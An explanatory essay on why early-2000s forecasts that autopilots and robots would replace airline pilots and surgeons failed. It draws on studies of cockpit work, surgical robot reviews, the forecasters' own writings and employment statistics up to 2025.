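# Why early-2000s forecasts that machines would replace pilots and surgeons failed

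## What autopilots and surgical robots did in the early 2000s

In the early 2000s, some writers and engineers forecast that autopilots would replace airline pilots within about two decades and that robots would replace surgeons. But airliners still fly with two pilots, and surgeons still control the robots they operate with. These failed forecasts have drawn new interest because people now make similar ones about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step work with little supervision.

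The forecasters could point to existing machines. By 2003, autopilots flew most of a typical airline flight, many airliners could land themselves in fog, and one surgical robot cut bone without anyone holding the tool.

### A flight from Newark to San Juan

Midkiff, Hansman and Reynolds (2004), in *Air Carrier Flight Operations*, followed an airline crew through a working day, using the paperwork for a Boeing 757 flight from Newark to San Juan, Puerto Rico. A captain, who is responsible for the whole flight, and a first officer fly the 1,453 nautical miles in about three and a half hours. Before departure they go through a plan drawn up by a dispatcher on the ground, which the captain has to agree to. The plan allows 26,662 pounds of fuel for the trip but puts 41,064 pounds in the tanks at takeoff, mostly so that the aircraft can wait in a holding pattern, divert to St. Croix and still have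 a reserve.

At the gate, the pilots load the route into the flight management system, a computer that stores it as a series of points and calculates an efficient path through them. One pilot then reads the points back from the screen while the other checks them against the paper plan. From then on, the pilots can choose among three levels of automation. They can fly by hand, dial a heading, altitude or speed into a panel for the autopilot to hold, or connect the autopilot to the flight management system so that the aircraft follows the programmed route.

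Most pilots took off by hand. On the runway, one pilot called out the speeds, including the speed above which the aircraft could no longer stop safely and had to take off, even on one engine. Pilots switched on the autopilot during the climb or just after leveling off.

In cruise, the autopilot held course and altitude while the crew managed the flight. At each point on the route they compared time and fuel with the plan, since having less fuel than planned could mean a stronger headwind or a leak. They asked air traffic controllers for a different altitude when the ride was rough, steered around thunderstorms, and kept a diversion airport in mind in case a passenger fell ill or the San Juan airport closed. During the descent, a controller might tell them to cross a given point at 11,000 feet and 250 knots. The flight management system could calculate where to start descending, and most pilots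 checked its answer with a rule of thumb of three miles for every thousand feet of descent.

Around the same time, *Concurrent Task Demands in the Cockpit*, by the NASA researchers Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi, described what they had watched from the jumpseat, the spare seat in the cockpit. Loukopoulos alone observed 60 Boeing 737 flights. Airline manuals laid out the work as a neat sequence of steps, but interruptions and overlapping tasks kept breaking it up. A first officer might be checking the captain's route along the taxiways, listening to the radio for a change of runway and finishing a calculation left over from the gate, all at once. In one incident from a file of pilots' own reports, a warning light interrupted a first officer halfway through the checklist before takeoff. After dealing with it, the first officer went back to the checklist but skipped the line about setting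 the wing flaps. A horn sounded as the crew began the takeoff, and they stopped. The researchers took notes but did not count events, so their work gives no rate for such slips. Their examples also come from taxiing, which the autopilot did not handle.

### Landing automatically

In an automatic landing, or autoland, the aircraft is flown by its own systems, which pilots normally set up and monitor. The technology was already old by 2003. Patrick Smith, an airline pilot and columnist, dates the first jet that could do it, the British de Havilland Trident, to 1967. Transmitters beside the runway send out two radio beams, one marking the line of the runway and the other a descent slope of about three degrees, and the autopilot follows them to the ground. Airbus' *Autoland Tests* (2023) describes autoland as a way to land when visibility is too poor for a manual landing, and the function is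 certified on Airbus aircraft even for flight with one engine out.

The crew still had plenty to do in an automatic landing. Pilots have to establish beforehand that the aircraft's systems and the runway's guidance allow a safe one, checking details such as the runway's slope and the terrain in front of it, according to *Potential Flight Hazards*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. They also extend the flaps and landing gear and slow the aircraft. The pilot in Smithsonian Magazine's *Let George Fly the Plane* stayed ready to take over throughout, and had used autoland only once in truly low visibility, in fog at Los Angeles.

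Automatic landings were rare. Ask the Pilot's *We are told that planes basically fly themselves. How true is this?* estimates that fewer than one landing in a hundred is automatic, and a 2013 National Geographic interview says pilots fly more than 99 percent of landings by hand. Both figures come from Smith, so they are a single informed estimate. The European Commission's *Few aeroplanes land automatically but new systems could make this the norm* also gives about 1 percent, "by some estimates". None of these sources provides a count, and their estimates date from after 2003. But they fit the routine that Midkiff and colleagues described in 2004, in which pilots typically switched off the autopilot somewhere between arriving in the airport's area and the final approach.

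The low share of automatic landings had little to do with whether the equipment worked. Smith explained in a Salon column (2010) that an automatic landing tends to be more work for the crew than a manual one. It also needs a suitable runway and moderate crosswinds. In the worst visibility the rules required either autoland or a display that projects guidance into the pilot's line of sight, but airports handled fewer arrivals on those days, which caused delays. On clear days pilots could choose, and many airlines encouraged them to fly by hand to maintain the skill.

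### Two robots in the operating room

The da Vinci system, which US regulators cleared in 2000, is a teleoperated surgical robot whose instruments move only as a surgeon at a console directs. *Robotic Technology in Surgery*, a review by Camarillo, Krummel and Salisbury, two engineers and a surgeon at Stanford, describes how an operation with it ran.

Robotic arms hold the instruments and a camera, which enter the patient through incisions about a centimeter long. The surgeon sits at a console across the room, watching a three-dimensional picture and moving a pair of hand controls. A computer reads the position of the hands more than 1,300 times a second and drives the motors so that the instrument tips make the same movements. It can make the movements smaller and filter out tremor. In ordinary keyhole surgery, a long tool pivots at the incision, so its tip goes left when the hand goes right,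 and the computer corrects for this. A small joint near the tip of the robotic instrument bends and turns much as a wrist does.

The surgical robot's computer ran continuously but made no decisions about the operation. The surgeon chose where to cut, how hard to pull and when to stop. The controls gave the surgeon almost no feeling from soft tissue, and a surgeon who did not watch the thread closely while stitching would snap it before feeling any strain. An assisting surgeon and nurses stood at the table and changed the instruments. If the system detected an internal fault, it shut down and alerted the surgeon.

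Robodoc, which German patients later sued over, worked quite differently. It did one part of a hip replacement, milling the cavity in the thighbone that holds the stem of the artificial joint. Before the operation, the surgeon used CT scans to choose the implant and its position, and the system generated a cutting path from those choices. In the operating room, the surgeon located landmarks on the bone so that the machine could line up the scans with the leg. Robodoc then cut the cavity by itself.

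Surgical robots could cut bone along a path that a computer had planned from a scan. Bone is rigid and behaves predictably, so the path still fit during surgery. Soft organs shift and deform, and Camarillo and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet program a robot to remove a spleen on its own.

### Automation and autonomy, tasks and jobs

Automation is a machine carrying out a defined function that a person sets up and supervises. Autonomy is a machine choosing and carrying out actions, including in unplanned situations, without a person directing it. By these definitions, Robodoc's milling was automation, because the surgeon had settled what to cut before the cutter turned. Robodoc still looks like the more independent of the two machines, and Camarillo and colleagues called its milling autonomous. Autoland was also automation. It corrected for gusts all the way down, but it did not pick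 the runway or decide whether the weather called for another airport.

ATI's *The Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from the institute that funds British aerospace research, distinguishes automated from autonomous systems slightly differently. It defines an automated system as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and an autonomous system as one that can respond to situations its designers did not anticipate and may respond differently on another day. The ability to handle unanticipated situations matters more for the forecasts than repeatability does. A chess program can be perfectly repeatable and still choose its own moves, and a pilot's replacement would have to cope with unexpected situations whether or not its responses were repeatable.

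Smith made the pilots' case in National Geographic, arguing that a plane can no more fly itself than an operating room can perform a transplant. The comparison goes a little far, because an autopilot does hold the course, while an operating room's equipment does not hold the scalpel. But the crew still had to choose the course and notice when it was no longer the right one.

A task is one piece of work, such as holding an altitude of 37,000 feet or milling a cavity, while a job is a bundle of tasks plus responsibility for the result. The captain's job included deciding how much fuel to take in Newark, dealing with the sick passenger over the Atlantic and having the authority to break a rule in an emergency. Camarillo and colleagues drew a similar distinction in surgery when they compared robots with surgeons in training. A medical student holds the camera or closes the skin, a resident takes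 on riskier steps, and only the fully trained surgeon has total responsibility.

The researchers also ranked the machines by how large a part each played in an operation and how much it did unaided, and found that machines with a larger part did less unaided. A CT scanner ran entirely by itself but barely affected the patient. Robodoc, in the middle, did one risky step from a plan. The da Vinci worked inside the patient for hours but did nothing unaided. The ranking was based on the researchers' judgment, not measurements, but it describes a pattern that forecasters could easily have missed, in which the robot with the largest part in surgery was the furthest from replacing anyone.

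### Three kinds of forecast

The forecast "Robots will do surgery by 2020" can mean at least three things. A capability forecast gives a date by which a machine will be able to do a task. A deployment forecast gives a date by which the machine will be in ordinary use. A displacement forecast gives a date by which people will lose the work to it.

Machines can gain a capability without being widely used, and they can be widely used without replacing people. A forecast in 1960 that jets would be able to land themselves within ten years would have been correct, since the Trident could do so well before 1970. A forecast that most landings would be automatic by 2003 would have been badly wrong, even though the capability had existed for 36 years. Practically every airline flight used an autopilot, but there were still two pilots in the cockpit. Surgeons had used robots in many thousands of operations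 by the time of the Stanford review, but those using the da Vinci still made the same share of the decisions.

Displacement can happen, of course, and for one member of the cockpit crew it already had.

### Why extrapolation looked reasonable

Older jets such as the Boeing 727 carried a flight engineer to manage the engines and other systems. Newer jets automated that work and dropped the position. Other crew positions had already been cut before then. ATI's paper shows four people in the cockpit of the de Havilland Comet of 1952, three in a Boeing 747 of 1983 and two in a modern Airbus. Anyone extending that trend in 2003 would have predicted cockpits with one person, and later with nobody.

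Autopilots had also improved steadily. By 2000, three generations of flight automation were in service, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Approach-and-landing Accident Reduction Tool Kit* (2000). The oldest could navigate automatically only from side to side, while the newest handled both the route and the vertical profile throughout the flight. Safety also seemed to be improving. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) found that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the generation before them. The FAA team also heard repeatedly from pilots whose automation had surprised them, with questions such as "What is it doing now?", but someone looking for a trend could have seen these surprises as early problems that would be fixed.

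The number of transistors on a chip had been doubling about every two years for decades, and surgery was one field that benefited. A 1972 proposal for NASA called for surgeons to operate by remote control on astronauts in orbit. Camarillo and colleagues noted that the robots and computers of the time made this impossible. Within thirty years, faster computers and smaller parts had helped surgeons operate from a console across the room from the patient, though signal delay over long distances remained a problem.

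The same three researchers thought that a robot able to perform intricate and varied surgery on its own might be far off, because it would need much better algorithms and far more computing power than they had. Given the previous half century of advances, they thought it was a reasonable hope, but they did not predict a date.

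## Who forecast replacement, by what date and how firmly

The Stanford researchers who hoped for a robot that could operate on its own did not say when it might arrive. A few other people gave dates for the replacement of pilots, and one of them expected surgeons to be replaced too. Some wrote "could" or "may" and others wrote "will", and people who retell old forecasts tend to leave out this difference.

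### Marshall Brain on pilots and surgeons

The boldest date came from *Robotic Nation* (2003), in which Brain, an American writer and entrepreneur, forecast that robots would put more than half of the American workforce out of work by 2055. Brain reached this conclusion after ordering dinner from a touch screen at McDonald's, the fifth automated system used that day.

Brain asked which large group of employees would lose their jobs to machines first, and answered, "Chances are that it will be pilots." He argued that cockpits already had autopilots, that pilots made mistakes and cost airlines a great deal, and that aircraft would soon be able to take off, cruise and land without help. He wrote that eliminating pilots "could happen as early as 2015".

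That phrase gives only the earliest date Brain thought possible. Brain named no latest date, so the sentence would be consistent with pilots losing their jobs in 2015 or in 2040. But readers would have expected it fairly soon, since Brain forecast that most other workers would lose their jobs from about 2030.

The same essay contains a history written as if looking back from 2055, in which robots fly planes and run air traffic control. Brain meant this part seriously and called humanoid robots "as inevitable as airplanes". In its hospitals, robots look after patients, cook and do much of the paperwork, but Brain did not mention surgery there.

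Brain also wrote a blog called Robotic Nation, like the essay. Its November 2003 page *Fedex Robots* predicted, without the essay's hedges, that advanced autopilots would eliminate pilots from the cockpit "over the next 10 to 20 years", or between 2013 and 2023. Elsewhere on the page, Brain expected FedEx to replace its pilots, customer service agents and drivers over 20 to 30 years. The two ranges don't strictly conflict, because the longer one covers drivers too, but they suggest that the dates were rough.

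Brain next wrote that "in the same way", completely robotic surgeons would displace human ones as robots' vision improved. They would train on simulators around the clock and never get tired or ill, and once they were better than human surgeons, human surgeons would "cease to exist". Brain stated this outcome without qualification but gave no date for it, as the forecast of 10 to 20 years applied only to pilots. Brain's other writing points to a later date for surgeons. In the 2055 scenario, the first machines that can see and handle objects about as well as people leave the laboratory only in 2025, and a robot surgeon would have needed those abilities.

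Brain thought pilots could be replaced first because aircraft had radar, a technology more than half a century old, and so did not need to see. This reasoning was weak because automatic landings in 2003 relied on radio beams from the runway, not radar, and pilots still looked out of the window to taxi.

### A story that reads like a forecast

Brain returned to pilots in February 2004, in a post now on the Robotic Nation page *Computers get more and more creative* (2004). The post lists reasons to replace them, then presents a fictional account, again told as history. In it, six airline accidents in 2008, all caused by pilot or controller errors, make the public nervous. In 2012 two airline pilots who are secretly terrorists fly their planes into a basketball arena and a political convention, killing nearly 50,000 people. By 2015 there are no human airline pilots left, and airlines have turned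 the cockpits into lounges.

This is the most definite statement about 2015 that Brain published, but it should not count as a forecast, because the story depends on a massacre in 2012 that nobody was predicting. In the story, the massacre turns the public against human pilots almost overnight, whereas in the essay airlines drop pilots because machines are cheaper and make fewer mistakes. The story also assumes that systems on the ground and in the aircraft already take off and land the planes automatically, which went well beyond what airlines were doing in 2004.

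### David Allerton and the aircraft of 2025

A more cautious forecast came from inside aviation. David Allerton, a professor who led the development of flight simulators at Cranfield University in Britain, gave it to David Learmount of the magazine Flight International. The article is undated, but Allerton said the same change would arrive "by about 2025" and was 25 to 30 years away, so the interview dates from around 2000 or a little earlier.

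Allerton forecast that new designs of civil and military aircraft introduced in 2025 might have no pilots, or might carry one as a last resort to reassure the passengers. Allerton also expected older aircraft, including fighters such as the Eurofighter and the F-22, to still be flying in 2025. Airlines can keep jets for decades, so even if Allerton had been exactly right, most airliners in 2025 would still have had pilots, and very few pilots would have had to lose their jobs by then.

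Allerton's forecast rested mainly on sensors. Allerton expected them to become much more reliable and so cheap that an aircraft could carry several of each without much extra weight or cost. Imaging systems would outperform pilots' eyesight, and software would be the weakest point. In passenger and cargo flying, the last reasons for keeping pilots would be the limits of that software and passengers' belief that a pilot made the flight safer. Allerton thought neither would hold in 25 to 30 years, and mused that the cockpit might have one big switch with which a pilot could turn off the computers and take over.

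Allerton also wrote that pilotless airliners would need a seamless worldwide network of control centers, exchanging routes and arrival times with each aircraft by data link. Plans for one existed, but individual countries might still control the budgets in 2025. Allerton therefore thought that airline pilots might have more secure jobs than military pilots. Combat aircraft did not depend on a worldwide agreement on air traffic control, and Allerton expected unmanned aircraft to outfly crewed fighters from about 2025. Military helicopter pilots had better prospects, since Allerton could not yet see computers taking over their work entirely.

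Allerton was confident that the reasons for keeping airline pilots would fade, but said only that pilotless airliners "may" come, and made them depend on an international project that might not happen.

### Doubts in the aviation industry

Some people in the business were much more skeptical about the near term. In an article on the cockpit of 2005, apparently from the mid-1990s and now in FlightGlobal's archive, the trade magazine Airline Business saw "no prospect whatever of pilotless flight". The writer expected artificial intelligence to serve as an adviser, watching for developing trouble and interrupting the captain with suggestions.

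The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the Airline Business writer was looking only about ten years ahead and Allerton was talking about 2025. Both also saw air traffic control as an obstacle. The Airline Business writer thought that aircraft would soon be able to navigate without equipment on the ground but would still be subject to air traffic control, and that change would come more slowly in Europe's crowded airspace than over the oceans or the United States.

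Boeing was noncommittal. Brain's February 2004 post quotes a news article in which James Wilkinson, a Boeing marketing manager, said the company was evaluating unmanned aircraft technology but had no plans to use it in commercial aircraft. He added that if a review showed that it made sense, Boeing "probably would include it". The article fairly described this as a refusal to rule out pilotless airliners. But a manufacturer that expected to sell them by 2015 would have needed plans by 2004, because new airliners take years to design and certify.

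### Targets for military aircraft

Forecasts of unmanned military aircraft were more official. In the defense authorization act for 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the deep-strike fleet, the aircraft that attack targets far behind enemy lines, be unmanned by 2010. But legislators may set a goal to push an organization along without believing that it will be met.

The Navy had reason to doubt the forecast. Paisley noted in *UAVs (Follow Up)* that the Air Force could operate unmanned jets from runways more than two miles long, while the Navy would have to land a 20,000-pound one on a ship. Even a brief break in the data link while the jet was taxiing would be dangerous. By the time Paisley wrote, the Pentagon had canceled the joint program meant to show that such aircraft were practical.

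The Pentagon made a similar forecast for fighters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?*, a Defense Department strategy paper from August 2005 predicted that unmanned aircraft would fly missions against enemy aircraft as early as 2020 and start to do the work of the F-15 and F-16 between 2020 and 2025. The magazine called this a surprise because people had thought unmanned air combat was much further off.

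A fleet can be a third unmanned and still employ a pilot for every aircraft in the air, because many unmanned aircraft have a pilot on the ground. Military planners, unlike airlines, also had to consider that an enemy could shoot a pilot down, which gave them a reason to take people out of the aircraft.

### What surgeons expected

Among surgeons, Richard Satava, a professor at the University of Washington, made the boldest dated predictions. He gave several, with different time horizons, in *Coming soon to an OR near you!*, a panel discussion from around 2006 that first appeared in OBG Management and also ran in The Hospitalist.

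The forecast with the nearest date was for an operating room with only the patient inside, while the surgeon operated by robot from outside. It held that "we could see that in the next 4–5 years", or by about 2011. The US military was funding a similar attempt, the Trauma Pod programme. The forecast was about replacing nurses and assistants, since the surgeon would still operate.

Satava also described robots replaying recorded operations, but only as a long-term prospect. Just before an operation, the surgeon would practice on an image of that patient, edit out the mistakes and send the corrected version to the robot. The robot would then repeat the surgeon's movements 7 to 15 times faster and 10 to 12 times more accurately. Removing an appendix would take ten minutes, and a Whipple procedure, a major operation on the pancreas, would take 45 minutes. This would apply Robodoc's kind of automation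 to soft organs, but the robot would have to adjust whenever an organ moved, because the recording would no longer match the patient.

Satava did raise the possibility that surgeons would lose their work, but to biotechnology rather than machines. If doctors could repair tissue at the molecular level, they might not need surgery at all, and biotechnology would either change the surgeon's work or put the surgeon "out of business". He thought this was 20 to 25 years away, or roughly 2026 to 2031.

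The other panelists were more cautious. Adrian Park, a surgeon at the University of Maryland, pointed to how long some keyhole techniques had taken to become mainstream over the previous 15 years. Hospitals were only then getting operating rooms suited to these techniques. Warren Sandberg, an anesthesiologist, thought that keeping a patient asleep was ready to be automated but doubted that anyone could program a robot to put a patient under. He did not know of anybody who had even tried to build a machine that could start an intravenous drip. Satava replied that his group had one.

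In *Trend in the Introduction and Development of Robotic Surgical Systems*, a review for a Japanese government institute, Okuwada (2004) instead expected robots to even out differences in surgeons' skill. An inexperienced surgeon would be able to handle instruments as precisely as a leading one, and older surgeons whose hands were no longer steady could keep working. Okuwada was also enthusiastic about remote surgery. In September 2001 a surgeon in the United States had operated over an optical fiber link on a 68-year-old woman in France. But Japan had only two da Vinci robots and five of a rival system, Zeus, and surgeons there had used them in about 100 trial operations. Some Japanese clinicians seemed to reject the machines.

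Surgeons who used the robots continued to describe them as tools. Around 2012, *Surgical treatment of parietal defects with "da Vinci" surgical robot* called them an "extension" of the surgeon's mind and hands and contrasted them with the autonomous robots of science fiction. The 2024 review *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* reports that even Axel Krieger, who created an experimental autonomous robot called STAR, believed that surgical robots were not intended to replace surgeons completely. People who build or use a machine have an interest in saying that it will not take anyone's job, so these statements are better evidence of what the profession said in public than of what would happen.

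### Two long lists of predictions

Brain, Allerton and Satava were individuals. Two documents from 2005 give a wider view, because their compilers tried to cover the whole of technology.

The *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005), from the British telecommunications company BT, listed hundreds of developments, each with a range of years. It forecast that robots would clean and carry things in hospitals by 2008–2012 and that most fighters and bombers would fly by remote control by 2013–2017. It also forecast fully self-driving cars, an AI member of parliament, and androids making up 10 percent of the population, all by 2016–2020.

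Neild and Pearson's list includes no airliner without pilots and no robot that replaced surgeons. The closest entry for airliners, in the section on security, is a "remote override capability on planes" by 2008–2012. They warned that they were only calling the entries possible, and they wanted readers to argue about them in workshops. But they had no obvious reason to leave out a pilotless airliner if they expected one, and it would have been among the less startling entries.

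The other document, NISTEP's *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005), was a Delphi survey, in which organizers send experts a questionnaire, show them the group's answers and then ask them again. NISTEP, Japan's science policy institute, asked about 2,300 researchers, engineers and other experts about 858 topics. More than 170 specialists had chosen the topics, looking 30 years ahead.

The experts surveyed gave separate dates for when a technology would work, which is close to a capability forecast, and when people would be able to use it in products and services, which is close to a deployment forecast. Across the areas of medicine, they expected an average gap of seven to nine years between the two dates. For example, they thought caregiver robots for severely disabled people would work by 2015 and be in use by 2024. The questionnaire had no question about whether anyone would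 lose a job.

In the transport topics, the experts forecast a pilotless low-altitude aircraft for watching territorial waters and disaster areas in 2022, and a pilotless high-altitude aircraft for communications and observation in 2023. They expected that by 2020 a system could drive a car along an expressway to its destination, and that by 2021 an aircraft could right itself if it lost stability during takeoff or landing, which would have helped pilots. The 80 health topics include robots for caregiving and for keeping children safe, but no robot surgeon.

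The institute cautioned that the topics reflected high expectations and were not a systematic inventory, and that the answers were opinions, not "the truth". A missing topic is also weaker evidence than one that experts rejected. But these specialists asked about a space plane capable of 25 times the speed of sound, so they were not avoiding ambitious ideas.

### The argument the forecasters shared

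Brain and Allerton came from different backgrounds but made much the same argument, that people cause most accidents and are expensive, while the hardware that could replace them keeps getting better and cheaper.

Allerton said that 70 to 80 percent of accidents had a significant human error somewhere in the chain of causes. Brain added that pilots could be drunk, sick or drowsy. Brain's evidence about surgeons was an airport advertisement in which an orthopedic association encouraged patients to have the surgeon sign the body part to be operated on. Brain inferred that mistakes must be rampant. The advertisement shows that surgeons sometimes operated on the wrong part, but it gives no rate. Operating on the wrong part is also a mistake in the plan, so a robot that carried out the same plan perfectly would make it too.

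A more serious problem with the accident figure is that it leaves out flights on which something failed and the crew dealt with it. As a hypothetical example, if airlines made ten million flights a year and had ten accidents, eight of them involving pilot error, removing the pilots could prevent at most eight accidents. But if crews also rescued one flight in a million from a failure that the automation could not have handled, removing them would cause ten new accidents. Judging whether removing pilots would make flying safer therefore also requires an estimate of these rescues, which neither forecaster gave.

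Brain called pilots "incredibly expensive", noted that robots do not sleep, and expected robot doctors to cost almost nothing compared with human ones. Allerton pointed out that the military would save money on cockpits and training. Neither estimated how much an airline would save or compared the savings with the price of the new airborne and ground systems.

The dates came mostly from trends in computing power. Processing power that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty. Brain projected from this trend that a $500 machine would carry out ten trillion operations a second in 2020, and that a $1,000 machine would be as powerful as a human brain around 2040. *Robotic Nation FAQ* used chess as its example. Computers had lost to strong players for decades, but once they had enough processing power, winning was "trivial". Brain expected the same thing to happen in the job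 market between 2030 and 2040.

A chess program has fixed rules and can see the whole board, while a captain may have to deal with a sick passenger, a closed airport and a misleading instrument on the same flight. Faster chips help, but they do not determine when someone will write software that can handle such a flight. Both forecasters knew this. Allerton called software the weakest point, and Brain admitted that good vision algorithms did not exist yet. They still based the date on the trend in hardware, and only hoped the software would be ready by then.

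Brain expected gradual improvement to solve the problem of unusual situations. A robot receptionist might at first handle 95 percent of visitors and call a person for the rest, then reach 97 percent, 99 percent and 99.8 percent. This is a reasonable account of how a receptionist's job could shrink, because a visitor can wait while the robot fetches somebody. An airline with a thousand pilotless flights a day, 99.8 percent of them handled without help, would need a person to step in on two of them, sometimes within seconds and far from land. It would have to keep qualified people ready, and the simplest place to keep them is in the cockpit.

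### Whether the professions believed it

In the early 2000s, Brain, a writer who did not run an airline, expected autopilots to replace pilots within two decades. Allerton, an aviation engineer, partly shared that expectation, but was discussing new designs and gave reasons why airliners might lag. A trade journalist ruled out pilotless flight for the near future, and Boeing had no plans for it.

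Forecasts that machines would replace surgeons were weaker than those about pilots. Brain was sure that robots would displace surgeons, but neither he nor the Stanford researchers gave a date. Satava gave dates, but for an operating room without staff and for biological treatments that would make surgery unnecessary. Okuwada expected robots to make surgeons better at their jobs. Of all these forecasts, only the military ones had institutional backing.

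These documents do not measure what most pilots or surgeons privately thought. Trade magazines also favor provocative interviews, and Learmount's opened with a warning that children born that day might not be able to make flying a lifelong career. But if engineers had commonly expected either profession to end within twenty years, that forecast should have appeared in BT's list or among the transport and health topics in the Japanese survey.

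### Why people remember the bold forecasts

The forecasts that people repeat decades later are a biased sample. Popular Science's *A Look At the High-Tech Future of Japan* (2010) introduced a new round of the Japanese survey by recalling two old predictions. In 1997 the experts had expected internet phone service by 2003, the year Skype appeared, and in 1992 they had expected an HIV vaccine by 2002. Both make good reading because one was a striking success and the other a striking failure. But the 2005 survey alone had 858 topics, and two examples are almost no evidence of how the rest turned out.

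Suppose that in 2003 five experts in a hundred expected pilotless airliners within twenty years. Twenty years later, a writer looking for a failed prediction quotes one of the five, because a correct forecast that airliners would still have pilots is not newsworthy. A reader who sees only that quotation will conclude that experts got it wrong, when 95 of the hundred got it right. In fields where the change did come, the same habit misleads in the opposite direction, because the writer quotes the one person who predicted it.

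People also drop the qualifications when they repeat these forecasts. Brain's "could happen as early as 2015" easily becomes "by 2015", especially when one of his stories has the last airline pilot gone by that year. Allerton's "may" becomes "will", and a target that Congress set for the Air Force and the Navy becomes a prediction about pilots in general.

Past failed forecasts can help people judge new ones by showing how a line of reasoning can fail, for example through the gap between a hardware curve and working software. They cannot show how often such forecasts fail, because measuring that requires a list fixed in advance, with every item checked, including the dull ones. The organizers of the Japanese survey have done some of this by having panels sort topics into fully realized, partially realized and not realized.

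Neither Brain nor Allerton gave probabilities, which are needed to judge calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often forecasts come true. If Allerton's "may" meant a 30 percent chance, Allerton thought new airliners in 2025 would probably still have pilots.

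## What happened to pilots, surgeons and their machines

The United States had about 30 percent more airline pilots in 2025 than in 2003, when Brain forecast that machines would eliminate them. Surgeons did more than three million operations with da Vinci robots in 2025, and directed the instruments in all of them. Machines did take over some flying outside the airline cockpit, along with some surgical cutting in single steps that a surgeon had planned.

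### Counting airline pilots

American employers had 79,770 airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers in May 2003, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003*. By May 2025 they had 103,560, according to *Airline Pilots, Copilots, and Flight Engineers Salary* on Wagedex, a website that republishes the bureau's figures. The bureau's *National Aviation Day 2025* (2025) gives 99,300 for 2024, so most of the increase had happened by then.

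The bureau surveys employers, so it leaves out the self-employed, but that hardly matters for airline pilots, nearly all of whom work for a company. A bigger limitation is that the survey counts jobs without recording what people do in them, so a pilot who lands by hand every day counts the same as one who watches the autopilot land.

The size of the increase also depends on the starting year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* gives 88,040, but that early survey was so imprecise that the true number could have been anywhere from about 73,000 to 103,000. The lowest of these counts is 68,350, from the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*.

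One pilot job in seven disappeared between 2003 and 2011 because the airline industry was struggling. Several large American airlines went bankrupt in those years, and average pay fell from $129,880 to $118,070. In 2011 the job losses might have looked like evidence for Brain's forecast, but airliners had two pilots throughout. A few of the lost jobs may have belonged to the last flight engineers, whom the bureau counts together with pilots. By 2025 there were more pilot jobs than in 2003.

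### Whether more flights hid a loss of jobs

The number of jobs can hold steady or rise even as machines replace workers. If airlines replaced one of the two pilots on each flight with a machine and doubled their flights, they would employ as many pilots as before.

A hidden loss of cockpit jobs would have made pilot jobs grow more slowly than flights, but they grew faster. Pilot jobs increased by 52 percent between 2011 and 2025. FAA (2026), the regulator's latest long-range forecast, gives past counts of takeoffs and landings at airports with control towers. Airlines, commuter carriers and air taxis together made 22.1 million in 2010 and 24.4 million in 2025, an increase of 11 percent. The air carrier category alone, which covers the larger aircraft, grew by 38 percent.

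The comparison is rough because it starts from the year with the fewest pilots, the airport counts include foreign airlines, and a long flight needs more pilot hours than a short one. But if crews had been cut by anything close to half, the comparison would still show it.

Pay and productivity figures also give little sign that machines replaced pilots. The median airline pilot earned $125,030 in 2003 and $232,140 in 2025, while consumer prices rose by about three quarters. Brain had expected airlines to replace pilots because of their expense, but airlines hired more of them at slightly higher real pay. *Air Transportation*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that output per hour worked fell by 2.3 percent in 2023, rose by 0.4 percent in 2024 and fell by 5.5 percent in 2025. Output per hour normally rises when machines take over a lot of work, but this measure covers everyone in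 the industry, including mechanics and ticket agents, so a small change in the cockpit would not show up in it.

Airlines and charter companies employed 91,010 pilots in 2025, up from 70,280 in 2003. They had about 576,800 employees of all kinds in November 2026, according to a preliminary estimate, up from 567,900 in August.

### Licenses

The FAA's *U.S. Civil Airmen Statistics* counts licenses rather than jobs. It defines an active pilot as someone who holds both a pilot certificate, the FAA's term for a license, and a valid medical certificate. The count therefore includes retired captains who still pass the medical and people who fly private company jets.

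According to the FAA, the number of people with an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade, rose from 142,198 in 2010 to 181,742 in 2025. Some of that rise came from a 2013 rule that required first officers at U.S. airlines to hold this certificate, where a lower grade used to be enough. The license count is therefore weaker evidence of demand for pilots than the payroll count, which also rose.

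The agency expects 216,300 such pilots in 2046, so it does not expect pilots to disappear in the next twenty years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also forecasts that jobs for airline and commercial pilots will grow 4 percent between 2024 and 2034, with about 18,200 openings a year, many of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. These forecasts could also be wrong, and a forecast that extends past trends would miss a sudden change.

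License records do show displacement among flight engineers, whose job newer jets had eliminated. A chart of the 2025 data by FLYING, an aviation magazine, lists flight engineers and flight navigators among the declining categories. Few people notice this decline in the employment figures because the bureau counts the remaining flight engineers with pilots, a much larger and growing group.

### Surgeons and three million robotic operations

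The evidence on the number of surgeons is thinner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 49,380 in May 2025, including 14,100 orthopedic surgeons, 8,950 ophthalmologists and 1,190 pediatric surgeons. It lists 21,260 obstetricians and gynecologists separately, although many of them operate. The survey omits the self-employed, which matters much more for surgeons than for pilots because surgeons often own their practices. When a surgeon sells a practice to a hospital and joins its payroll, the count rises by one even though no one new has started operating. Surgery was still a large and well-paid profession in 2025, with average pay of $364,360, but one year of data cannot show whether the number of surgeons was rising or falling.

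Intuitive, the company that makes the da Vinci surgical robot, counted about 3,153,000 operations with it in 2025, up from 2,683,000 in 2024. Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026) puts the all-time total at more than 20 million, so 2024 and 2025 account for more than a quarter of it. When Camarillo and colleagues reviewed the field in 2004, the total for all surgical robots was "many thousands". Intuitive (2026) reported 16 percent more da Vinci operations in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 431 new da Vinci systems placed with customers, up from 367.

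These are one company's worldwide estimates, which exclude other manufacturers' robots, and the 2025 figure was preliminary. They don't show whether patients did better, or whether surgeons would otherwise have done the same operations with ordinary keyhole tools.

Every one of these operations needed a surgeon. If each surgeon did 150 robotic operations a year, to take a made-up figure, 3.15 million would keep 21,000 surgeons busy. Robots were in a sense taking over surgery, but as instruments, and sales figures alone don't show this. Forecasters like Okuwada, who expected robots to make surgeons better at their work, came closest to this outcome.

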